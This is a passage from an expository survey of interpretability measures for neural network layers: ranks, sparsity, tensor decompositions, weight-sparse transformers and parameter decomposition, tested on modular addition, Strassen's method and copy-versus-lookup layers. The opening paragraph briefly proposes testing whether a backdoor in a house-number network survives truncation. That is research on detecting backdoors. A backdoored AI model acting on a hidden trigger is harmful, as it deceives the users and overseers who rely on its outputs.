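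Dooms and colleagues suspect that the 14 reflects the complexity of the dataset. Training networks of several widths on the same images would be a simple test. If they are right, the number should stay near 14 as the width grows and change with a different dataset. They also saw the loss improve briefly after they removed about 90% of the dimensions. One possible reason they give is that the removed dimensions contained accidental correlations. Applying ODT to the backdoored house-number network would also show whether the backdoor survives a truncation that leaves the clean accuracy unchanged.

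The method would also need to work beyond stacks of bilinear layers. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) notes that this kind of diagonalisation assumes the tensor network is a tree, meaning that cutting any connection splits it in two, although it can still give meaningful results for other networks. CompInterp's project page describes work on extending the approach to convolutional networks and transformers.

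Even measurements of the whole network can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, one network with two bilinear layers can compute x₁²x₂² by multiplying x₁² and x₂², and another by squaring x₁x₂. ODT finds two dimensions between the layers in the first network and one in the second. For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately to keep the calculation manageable. The algorithm they print gives these two networks a similarity of 0, although their outputs are always equal.

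This distinction may matter to someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer, because the intermediate steps differ. But those steps depend on where one layer ends and the next begins. Gauderis and colleagues caution that layer boundaries need not match the units of computation a person would recognise, since it is often possible to merge several layers or spread a single layer over several.

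## Sparsity in a chosen basis

A rank is a count of directions or products, and it can be low even if nobody can interpret any of them. Researchers who already have a list of named features often want to know how many of those features interact. Interaction sparsity measures this as the number, or share, of a tensor's entries that are not negligible in a stated basis. In the running example, f(x) = (2·x₁·x₂, x₁²), the symmetrised tensor has 3 nonzero entries out of 8.

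### Rewriting a tensor in terms of features

To measure sparsity in terms of features, we first have to rewrite the tensor. Choose an output direction u and form its interaction matrix Q, as before. If the input is a sum of feature directions, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, then

u·y = Σⱼ Σₖ Mⱼₖ aⱼ aₖ,  where Mⱼₖ = dⱼ · (Q dₖ)

The entry Mⱼₖ measures how strongly features j and k jointly affect the output. Computing M for every output feature gives the whole tensor in the feature basis. When the output features come from an SAE, Pearce and colleagues use its encoder directions for u, so u·y is, apart from any bias, the input to the ReLU that gives the feature's strength.

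The formula doesn't require the features to be perpendicular, or even independent, so it also works for an SAE dictionary with more directions than dimensions. But such directions have to overlap, and the overlaps produce extra entries. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the single output x₁², and that there are three features 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Along the coordinate axes, the interaction matrix has one nonzero entry. In terms of the features it has nine:

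| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| d₂ | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| d₃ | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We would like to say that this layer squares the strength of feature 1. The other eight entries, which researchers call interference weights, exist only because the features overlap. They still affect the output. For example, if only feature 2 is present, with strength 2, the output is 1. The matrix still has rank one. Rewriting a tensor in this way preserves all its exact ranks as long as the input and output directions span their spaces.

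Interference makes it hard to decide which entries are negligible. For the not-good feature, Pearce and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.004 for typical entries, far below the strongest ones. But 2,048 input features give 4.2 million entries, and their squares add up to about 67. If the feature directions have length one, no entry can exceed 0.66, the size of the largest eigenvalue, so the 15 strongest pairs can contribute at most about 13. Most of the matrix's squared norm is therefore in the small entries, even though few entries are large.

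However, most of those small entries are inactive on any given input. With 30 input features active at a time, only 465 pairs contribute to any one output. If 30 output features are active as well, about 14,000 of the layer's 4.3 billion interactions matter on that input. This count depends on how many features are active, so it would be the same if every entry of the tensor were large. It also excludes interactions involving the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

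### Rank and sparsity can disagree

Two functions of n inputs show how far apart the measures can be:

| Function | Rank | Nonzero entries | With n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² | 1 | n² | rank 1, 262,144 entries |
| x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² | n | n | rank 512, 512 entries |

The first has rank one, but all its entries are nonzero. The second has full rank, but each input interacts only with itself.

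Changing the axes can change the number of entries without changing any rank. If we rotate the inputs of the running example by 45 degrees, so that x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the outputs become

2·x₁·x₂ = z₁² − z₂²  and  x₁² = ½z₁² + z₁z₂ + ½z₂²

The first output still has two nonzero entries, but the second now has four instead of one, so the total rises from 3 to 6 out of 8. The interaction matrices still have ranks 2 and 1, the Tucker rank is still (2, 2, 2), and the CP rank is still 3.

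A tensor's CP rank can't exceed its number of nonzero entries in any basis, because each nonzero entry is a rank-one term by itself. A tensor that is exactly sparse in a feature basis therefore also has a low CP rank, but a tensor with a low CP rank needn't be sparse in the chosen basis.

For a single output, the eigenvectors diagonalize the interaction matrix, so there is always a basis in which the number of nonzero entries equals the rank. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce et al., 2024) presents the eigendecomposition this way, as a set of eigenvectors with sparse interactions. For a digit classifier of width 300, the decomposition replaces 45,150 possible pairs of inputs with 300 squares. In a later paper, Pearce and colleagues call the same kind of structure low rank. For one matrix, "sparse in some rotated basis" and "low rank" mean the same thing, so sparsity is a separate finding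 only if the basis comes from somewhere other than the matrix itself. Pearce and colleagues also noted that their eigenvectors, unlike SAE features, need not be sparsely active.

### What each measure leaves to the researcher

Exact ranks stay the same under any invertible change of axes, so a researcher can't produce a low rank by choosing convenient features. Effective ranks are guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations. The drawback is that the components, even those of a unique CP decomposition, don't come with an interpretation.

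Sparsity uses directions that people have already labelled, so a large entry can be read as the effect of two features on a third. But the quality of the result depends on the dictionary of features. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into ten narrower ones, a single interaction can become ten, or a hundred if both inputs split this way, even though the layer hasn't changed.

This kind of splitting does happen. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They used dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. They point out that in the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example.

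A tutorial by researchers who work on bilinear networks nevertheless describes "a shift from rank-based toward sparsity-based methods" over the last few decades. It calls sparsity a good proxy for interpretable structure and recommends combining the two approaches.

The word "sparsity" also has several meanings, which are distinguished in a short online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. SAE training rewards activation sparsity, which means that few features are active on an input. Circuit sparsity means that few features interact, so it corresponds to interaction sparsity. Training for activation sparsity doesn't guarantee circuit sparsity. Jacobian SAEs, which the note mentions, are meant to achieve both by training dictionaries so that few output features respond to each input feature. In a bilinear layer, an output's response to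 feature j is 2·Σₖ Mⱼₖaₖ, so if few entries of M are large, few responses will be large.

Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary MLP layers are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. If this holds widely, researchers could measure sparsity along axes the network already has, without learning a dictionary first.

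### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another way to avoid choosing a dictionary is to fix the basis before training and force the network to be sparse in it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the fraction of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

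Sparsity makes the coordinate axes meaningful, because rotating them would make the weights dense. It doesn't make the matrices low rank. For example, a matrix with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column has full rank.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. They counted the nonzero weights, or edges, in the resulting circuit. At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same overall loss.

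The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These components have only 41 edges in total, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. A circuit for counting nested brackets has many more connections. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

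Analysis of the bracket circuit also correctly predicted an unexpected failure, which is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The complete sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

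The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable, although a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both sparser and more capable. Gao and colleagues haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

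### Small circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, though on one of the three tasks this was true of only two sparse models. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not match what the models computed.

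One test used the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

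Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The same objection applies to any search that rewards only small size and good performance, because deleting thousands of components at once leaves many ways to choose deletions whose errors cancel.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this problem by studying one weight at a time, without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, see where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short program that identifies those places. They accept the program as an explanation if restoring the weight only in the places it identifies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The program must also cover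 no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

By the strictest measure, explanations passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. (The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the rates in the results table.) The rates differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the explanations, but the order of the four models stayed the same. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no such short explanation. Some of those weights may have roles that the method can't express, because its programs could refer only to nearby words. A successful explanation also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

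### Many rank-one pieces, few in use

Parameter decomposition combines low rank with sparsity in existing networks. It writes the weights as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any given input. The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025), encouraged each piece to have low rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists APD's problems. Each piece was as large as the whole network and took as much memory, researchers had to guess in advance how many pieces an input would need, and the method estimated importance from gradients, which is often inaccurate.

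Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into outer products, W ≈ u₁⊗v₁ + u₂⊗v₂ + …. Unlike an SVD, it doesn't require perpendicular vectors, and it can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which allows for features in superposition. Each training step works as follows:

1. A small network estimates the importance g of each piece on the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
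2. SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and runs the network with these altered weights.
3. Training reduces the change in the output, the total importance, and the difference between W and the sum of the pieces.

A piece with g = 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unneeded pieces. This is a much stricter test than deleting all the unneeded pieces at once. A commenter on Drori's post recommends the same approach for pruned circuits.

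On small networks with known mechanisms, SPD recovered the right pieces almost exactly. One network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the pieces matched the 40 feature directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Another computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, but nearly all 50 pieces of its output matrix were in use together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 pieces as one mechanism of rank 50. So a mechanism isn't always a single rank-one piece, and SPD needs another step to group the pieces. The results also depend on how strongly training penalises importance. If the penalty is too small, several pieces respond to the same feature, and if it is too large, the output matrix splits into too many pieces.

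### A language model in pieces

VPD, the version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, replaces some of the random numbers with ones found by an adversarial search for the combination that damages the output most. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 weight matrices (excluding those that convert words to and from vectors) into about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. That is about nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768.

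The accuracy depends on what happens to the other pieces. In this table, the last column gives the share of its original training after which the model had the same loss:

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
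| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces therefore reproduce a noticeably weaker model. A strong adversary that searches for harmful combinations does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but they accept that the decomposition fails this stronger test.

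VPD avoided the splitting that affected transcoders. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number allowed ranged from half to four times the baseline. VPD also gave lower losses than transcoders with the same number of active components, though this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

A rank-one piece can still have several meanings. If two unrelated mechanisms write to the same direction u, their sum, u⊗v₁ + u⊗v₂ = u⊗(v₁ + v₂), is also rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to do one job when its input was positive and another when it was negative. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is used. A piece that matters on N inputs adds about N·log₂(1 + N) to the penalty. For N = 1,000 this is 9,967, while two pieces that matter on 500 inputs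 each add a total of 8,969. Training therefore favours the split, even though rank alone gives no reason to prefer it.

*Weights Read and Write Features*, a 2026 follow-up, applies VPD to GPT-2 small and seeks to tie the pieces to directions in activation space.

### Sparse paths and sparse attention

The model rarely needs any given VPD piece, but each piece can connect every input coordinate to every output coordinate. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the connections sparse instead, by approximating a weight matrix as a product AB in which both factors are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one path that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. The fit minimises errors on sample activations, although a variant uses only the weights.

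In tests on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders and similar methods with less than 1% as much data, and its circuits usually had fewer edges. The original VPD didn't reach the required accuracy in these experiments, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version for part of the comparison. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, after fine-tuning the nonzero entries. A path with few edges is easy to list, but the edges connect to coordinates of a densely trained model, which often have no clear meaning on their own. Sparse connections between features would be stronger evidence of a readable mechanism.

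*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a replacement attention layer called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which is meant to separate behaviours that an ordinary layer spreads over several heads. In Lorsa, He and colleagues found cleaner versions of known behaviours, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, as well as a new kind that works with characters instead of whole tokens. In automated tests, Lorsa's components were about as interpretable as SAE features. But He and colleagues built the low rank and the sparsity into the replacement, so neither is a measurement of the original layer.

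### From matrices back to tensors

The pieces these methods find in individual matrices can also describe how matrices interact. An attention score depends on the query and key matrices together, so it is a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each matrix. In the second attention layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, giving 720 pairs, compared with 589,824 pairs of coordinates. One of these pairs accounts for much of the attention to recent words in several heads, which measuring the rank of each head separately would not show. Both pieces in the pair matter at nearly every position, so this mechanism is simple but not sparsely used.

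The same calculation would work for a bilinear layer, y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)). Take one rank-one piece from each matrix: d⊗a from D, b⊗l from L and c⊗r from R, where a, b and c have one entry per hidden unit. Substituting them into the formula for the weight tensor gives

(Σₕ aₕ bₕ cₕ) · d⊗l⊗r

Each combination of three pieces contributes a rank-one term, and the sum in brackets is its strength. If most strengths were close to zero, the layer would have a short list of interactions between pieces, with directions that come from the weights and from how the network uses them. Sparse matrix decompositions don't guarantee this, because ten pieces in each matrix can still form a thousand combinations. The networks in these experiments have no exact weight tensor because they use ordinary activation functions, so the results don't show how many combinations a trained bilinear layer would need.

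## Testing the measures on mechanisms that are already known

A good measure of simplicity should give sensible results for simpler functions whose complete mechanism we can state. We can't check the rank of a language model's layer this way, because nobody knows the right answer.

In three of the four cases below, the inputs come in separate groups, such as the two numbers in a sum. Each group has its own mode, so no symmetrising is needed. If a bilinear layer takes both groups as one long vector, its symmetrised tensor contains every interaction twice, and some of the ranks go up.

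### A hidden target image

In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers to work out how a small network labels MNIST digits. The secret rule labels an image True if it is very similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to that picture's negative, in which light and dark are swapped, and False otherwise. Two researchers solved the original network with a mixture of methods, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

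Pearce and colleagues couldn't apply their method to the original architecture, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They used the score for True minus the score for False as the output direction. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero. The top eigenvector showed the target picture and was enough by itself to do the task.

It may seem surprising that a single square can express "similar to the picture or to its negative". Let s be the similarity to the picture and c the similarity to the negative. The eigenvector measures their difference, and

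(s − c)² = s² + c² − 2sc

is large when one similarity is high and the other low. The more literal s² + c² has rank two. The rank of one therefore depends partly on a cross-term that a person wouldn't think to mention.

The network also has to compare the square with a threshold, and it needed biases to do this well. Counting the constant input raises the rank to two, but one hidden unit is still enough, because λ(v·x)² − b is the product of √λ(v·x) − √b and √λ(v·x) + √b.

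Two smaller eigenvectors appeared to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation. The top eigenvector therefore shows the rule but leaves out these smaller parts of what the network computes.

This is a clear success for the rank of an interaction matrix, although the task suits the method because there is one meaningful output direction and the rule is already nearly a square. Sparsity would have been useless here because nearly all of the 614,656 pairs of the target's 784 pixels have a nonzero entry.

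### Addition on a clock

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Its tensor has one mode for each of the two numbers being added and one for the answer. An entry is 1 if the answer is correct for those two numbers and 0 otherwise. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, each with one correct answer, so 12,769 of the 1,442,897 entries are nonzero.

If the rows of an unfolding correspond to the answer, each row has 113 ones, and no two rows have a one in the same column. The rows are therefore perpendicular and equally long, so the rank is 113, the highest possible, and all the singular values are √113. The other two unfoldings give the same result. Because the singular values are equal, every effective rank is also 113, and there is no natural place to truncate. Judged by its unfoldings, this tensor has no low-rank structure.

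The CP rank does reveal some. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, use a standard formula from Fourier analysis. Let ω = e^(2πi/113), a complex number that, when raised to the powers 0 to 112, gives 113 evenly spaced points on a circle. The entry for numbers a and b and answer c is

(1/113) × the sum of ω^(r(a + b − c)) over r = 0, 1, …, 112

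If the answer is right, every term is 1 and so is the result. If it is wrong, the terms are spread evenly around the circle and cancel. Each term equals ω^(ra) · ω^(rb) · ω^(−rc), with one factor per mode, so it is a rank-one tensor. The CP rank over the complex numbers is therefore at most 113, and the unfoldings show that it can't be lower. An arbitrary array of this size would need about 4,282 terms.

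*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) notes that exact addition modulo 97 also uses every frequency r equally.

### Real numbers need more terms

A network's weights are real, so the complex terms have to combine in pairs. Frequencies r and −r together give a cosine of the angle 2πr(a + b − c)/113. To compute it, a network needs the cosine and sine of a sum of two angles, α from the first number and β from the second:

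cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The usual formulas for cos(α + β) and sin(α + β) take four products, but three are enough. Let P₁ = cos α cos β, P₂ = sin α sin β and P₃ = (cos α + sin α)(cos β + sin β). Then cos(α + β) = P₁ − P₂ and sin(α + β) = P₃ − P₁ − P₂. Yarotsky and colleagues show that two real terms are not enough. The best two-term approximations still miss a quarter of the squared norm, so the border rank is also three.

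With 56 pairs of frequencies and a single term for r = 0, this gives 3 × 56 + 1 = 169 real terms. The total could still be lower if different frequencies could share products. A short argument rules this out:

1. Treat the tensor as a way of multiplying two vectors with 113 entries each. In terms of frequencies, each vector consists of one real number and 56 complex numbers, and the operation multiplies matching components.
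2. Suppose that m products are enough. Each product reads one weighted sum of the first vector. These sums must include 113 independent ones, because otherwise some nonzero vector would go undetected.
3. For each of the 113 sums there is a vector that affects it and none of the other 112. Choose 57 of these vectors so that each of the 57 components is nonzero in at least one of them. Some mixture of the 57 has no zero components.
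4. The remaining 56 sums are zero for this mixture, so their products contribute nothing. But multiplying by the mixture is an invertible operation on 113 dimensions, so it needs at least 113 other products.

Hence m is at least 56 + 113 = 169. The same reasoning gives 224 if the terms may use only rational numbers, because the 56 complex components merge into a single block of dimension 112. *General Method for Prime-point Cyclic Convolution over the Real Field* (2019) builds its algorithm on this split into two blocks, but wrongly says that the split holds for the real numbers. The CP rank of the addition table is therefore 113, 169 or 224, depending on whether the terms may use complex, real or only rational numbers.

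### Five frequencies are enough

Small networks don't learn this whole table. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm. The network turns each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), combines them by the angle formulas above, and gives each possible answer c a score that is close to a weighted sum of five cosines:

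cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for the five values of k

Each cosine adds 2 to every unfolding rank and 3 to the real CP rank. The argument about shared products also applies here. With 10 dimensions in 5 blocks, it gives a minimum real CP rank of 5 + 10 = 15. The mechanism therefore has an unfolding rank of 10 and a real CP rank of 15.

Ten dimensions can replace 113 because the network only has to give the right answer the highest score. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer, so with equal weights it scores 5, while no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, with a score of 1 for the right answer and at most 0.9985 for the others. That mechanism has an unfolding rank of 2. The extra frequencies widen the gap between the right answer and the others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the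 network as adding the numbers on several circles at once, with only the correct answer scoring well on all of them.

The five-frequency mechanism gets every sum right, but it can capture at most 10/113, or about 9%, of the exact table's squared norm. A 90% threshold would reject it. The usual threshold fails here because a mechanism can choose the correct answer without closely reproducing the table.

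Sparsity depends just as heavily on the choice of basis. One axis per number is a natural choice, but it makes the five-frequency mechanism look dense, with all 1,442,897 scores nonzero. With sines and cosines as axes, only 20 entries are nonzero. The same change of basis reduces the exact table from 12,769 nonzero entries to 225.

The transformer has ReLU and softmax, so it has no exact weight tensor. But it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could compute every score. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the scores. The matrix that maps the hidden neurons to the scores has approximate rank 10, with a remainder below 0.55% of its norm. When they replaced the scores with the fitted cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part left out had made the predictions slightly worse.

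Other networks solve the task with different numbers of frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six in a recurrent network, which would make the ranks 12 and 18. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a network that uses all the frequencies. A rank measured in one of these networks therefore describes that network and is little evidence of how hard addition is.

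### What a bilinear layer did

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on addition modulo 113, using 60% of the sums. The layer's output rank is therefore at most 64, which is too low to reproduce the exact table but well above what five frequencies require.

The layer learned the training sums almost immediately. Accuracy on the other sums stayed near chance for a while and then jumped to 100%, a pattern known as grokking. The experimenters compared the symmetrised tensors of many saved versions and found that they fell into three distinct groups: those from the initial weights, the period of memorisation, and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after the jump in accuracy, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also stopped falling.

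Nanda and colleagues had found a related pattern in their transformer, where the general mechanism formed before the jump in accuracy, which came while weight decay was removing the memorised part. In both experiments, accuracy alone was a poor indicator of when the mechanism changed. The bilinear experiment measures similarity between versions rather than rank, so it doesn't test the figures of 10 and 15. Counting the frequencies and computing the unfolding ranks at each step would take little extra work and show whether the ranks fall as the general solution replaces the memorised one.

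### Strassen's seven products

So far, a shorter list of terms has usually been easier to understand. Matrix multiplication is the best-known exception. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B takes eight products, two for each entry of the result C:

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁,  c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁,  c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

The tensor has four entries along each mode and eight nonzero entries in total. Each output has an interaction matrix of rank 2, and the Tucker rank is (4, 4, 4). In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method with seven products, which Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3 × 3 Matrices*, writes out:

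| Product | Formula |
|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ |
| m₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) |
| m₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) |

The entries of the result are then

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇,  c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅

c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄,  c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

For example, m₃ + m₅ is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave c₁₂. No method uses fewer than seven products, so the CP rank is 7. The border rank is also 7, so approximating the tensor arbitrarily closely still takes seven products. *Border rank lower bounds beyond weak border apolarity* credits this result to Landsberg (2006).

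Most people would find the eight-term method much easier to understand. Each term multiplies one entry of A by one entry of B, and all eight products appear in the result. Strassen's m₁ contains a₁₁b₂₂, which appears nowhere in the result, so other products have to cancel it. The formulas are easy to check, but checking them doesn't explain why they work. Strassen's method also takes 18 additions and has 36 nonzero coefficients in its vectors, compared with 4 and 24 for the eight-term method.

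Someone who interpreted such a layer by finding its shortest CP decomposition would therefore get the less readable description. That decomposition also isn't unique. For any invertible 2×2 matrices P, Q and R, you can multiply PAQ⁻¹ by QBR⁻¹ with Strassen's method and recover AB from the result. Every choice gives another set of seven products, often with messy coefficients. All the seven-term methods are related in this way, so a numerical fit would return an arbitrary member of an infinite family.

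A low CP rank is still useful to know. If a layer with only seven hidden units multiplied 2×2 matrices correctly, it would have to use some version of Strassen's method, and someone looking for the usual eight products wouldn't find them. The CP rank correctly gives the minimum number of products the layer needs, but it doesn't measure how easily a person can follow them.

### Larger matrices

The usual method for multiplying two 3×3 matrices takes 27 products, and the best known method takes 23. Perminov reports that the CP rank is known to be between 21 and 23, and that 23 is the minimum if all the coefficients are whole numbers. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) proves an earlier, weaker bound of 22 products for whole-number coefficients. AI agents wrote its million-line, computer-checked proof. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix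 multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) extends this kind of work to rectangular matrices.

Unlike the seven-term methods for 2×2 matrices, the 23-term methods for 3×3 matrices are not all related by the symmetries of matrix multiplication. Perminov published 62,029 of them, no two of which are related in this way. More than half came from a search that combines gradient descent with alternating least squares, two standard ways to fit a CP decomposition. Someone who fitted 23 terms to a layer that multiplies 3×3 matrices could therefore get any of tens of thousands of different explanations, all exact and with the same number of terms.

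Records for other sizes also change quickly. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) lowered the best known number of products for 207 matrix formats. For very large matrices, the CP rank of n×n multiplication grows roughly like n^ω. The usual method gives an exponent of 3, and Strassen's method, applied repeatedly to blocks, gives about 2.81. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) turned the proof into an explicit method. In November, OpenAI claimed in a preprint that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that only part of that proof is computer-checked.

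The gap between the shortest decomposition and the usual one widens as matrices grow. The usual method needs n³ terms, but the same rule describes it at every size. Each entry of the result combines one row of A with one column of B.

### Copying and looking up

The last test compares two layers with the same parts. Each has n items, of which one is present at a time, and a gate g that is 1 when the layer is switched on and 0 when it is off. The first layer copies:

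output i = g · xᵢ

The second looks up each item in a fixed but arbitrary table that assigns every item its own output:

output t(i) = g · xᵢ

For example, the items could be countries. The first layer would then repeat the country's name, and the second would give its capital.

Both tensors have n nonzero entries, each of which is a separate rank-one term. The interaction matrix of each output has rank 1. With separate modes for the output, the item and the gate, the Tucker rank is (n, n, 1) and the CP rank is n. These values are the same for both layers because the second tensor is the first with its outputs reordered, and reordering an axis doesn't change the ranks, the singular values or the number of nonzero entries. Therefore, none of the measures can distinguish the two layers for any n.

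But a person would describe the two layers very differently. The sentence "When the gate is on, repeat the item" completely describes the first, copying layer. To describe the second, someone has to list all n pairs, which takes a thousand lines if n is 1,000.

In isolation, the two layers differ only in the names of their outputs, and with suitable names the lookup table would be a copy as well. In a network, however, later layers treat each output direction in a particular way, so a researcher can't freely reassign its meaning. If direction 7 makes the network print "Paris", then the layer that sends France to direction 7 contains a fact about the world.

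A trained network can compute its answers with a rule or recall them from a memorised list. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses modular addition as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training sums and one that uses the trigonometric algorithm, and suggests that only these two kinds of circuit matter for the loss.

### Description length

The copy is simpler because it has a shorter description. The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description in a stated language. Ranks and sparsity can be seen as stand-ins for this quantity, each tied to a very limited language. The language for sparsity allows only lists of nonzero entries, and the language for CP rank allows only lists of rank-one terms. Neither can express the instruction "do the same for every item".

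For n = 1,000, a list of entries takes about 20 bits per entry to record the item and the output, or 20,000 bits for either layer. If the language also allows loops, the copy takes only a single line, but the lookup table can't shrink nearly as much. There are 1000! possible tables, and telling them apart takes about 8,529 bits. A few tables have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but there are too few short descriptions for most tables to have one, so almost all of them need close to 8,529 bits.

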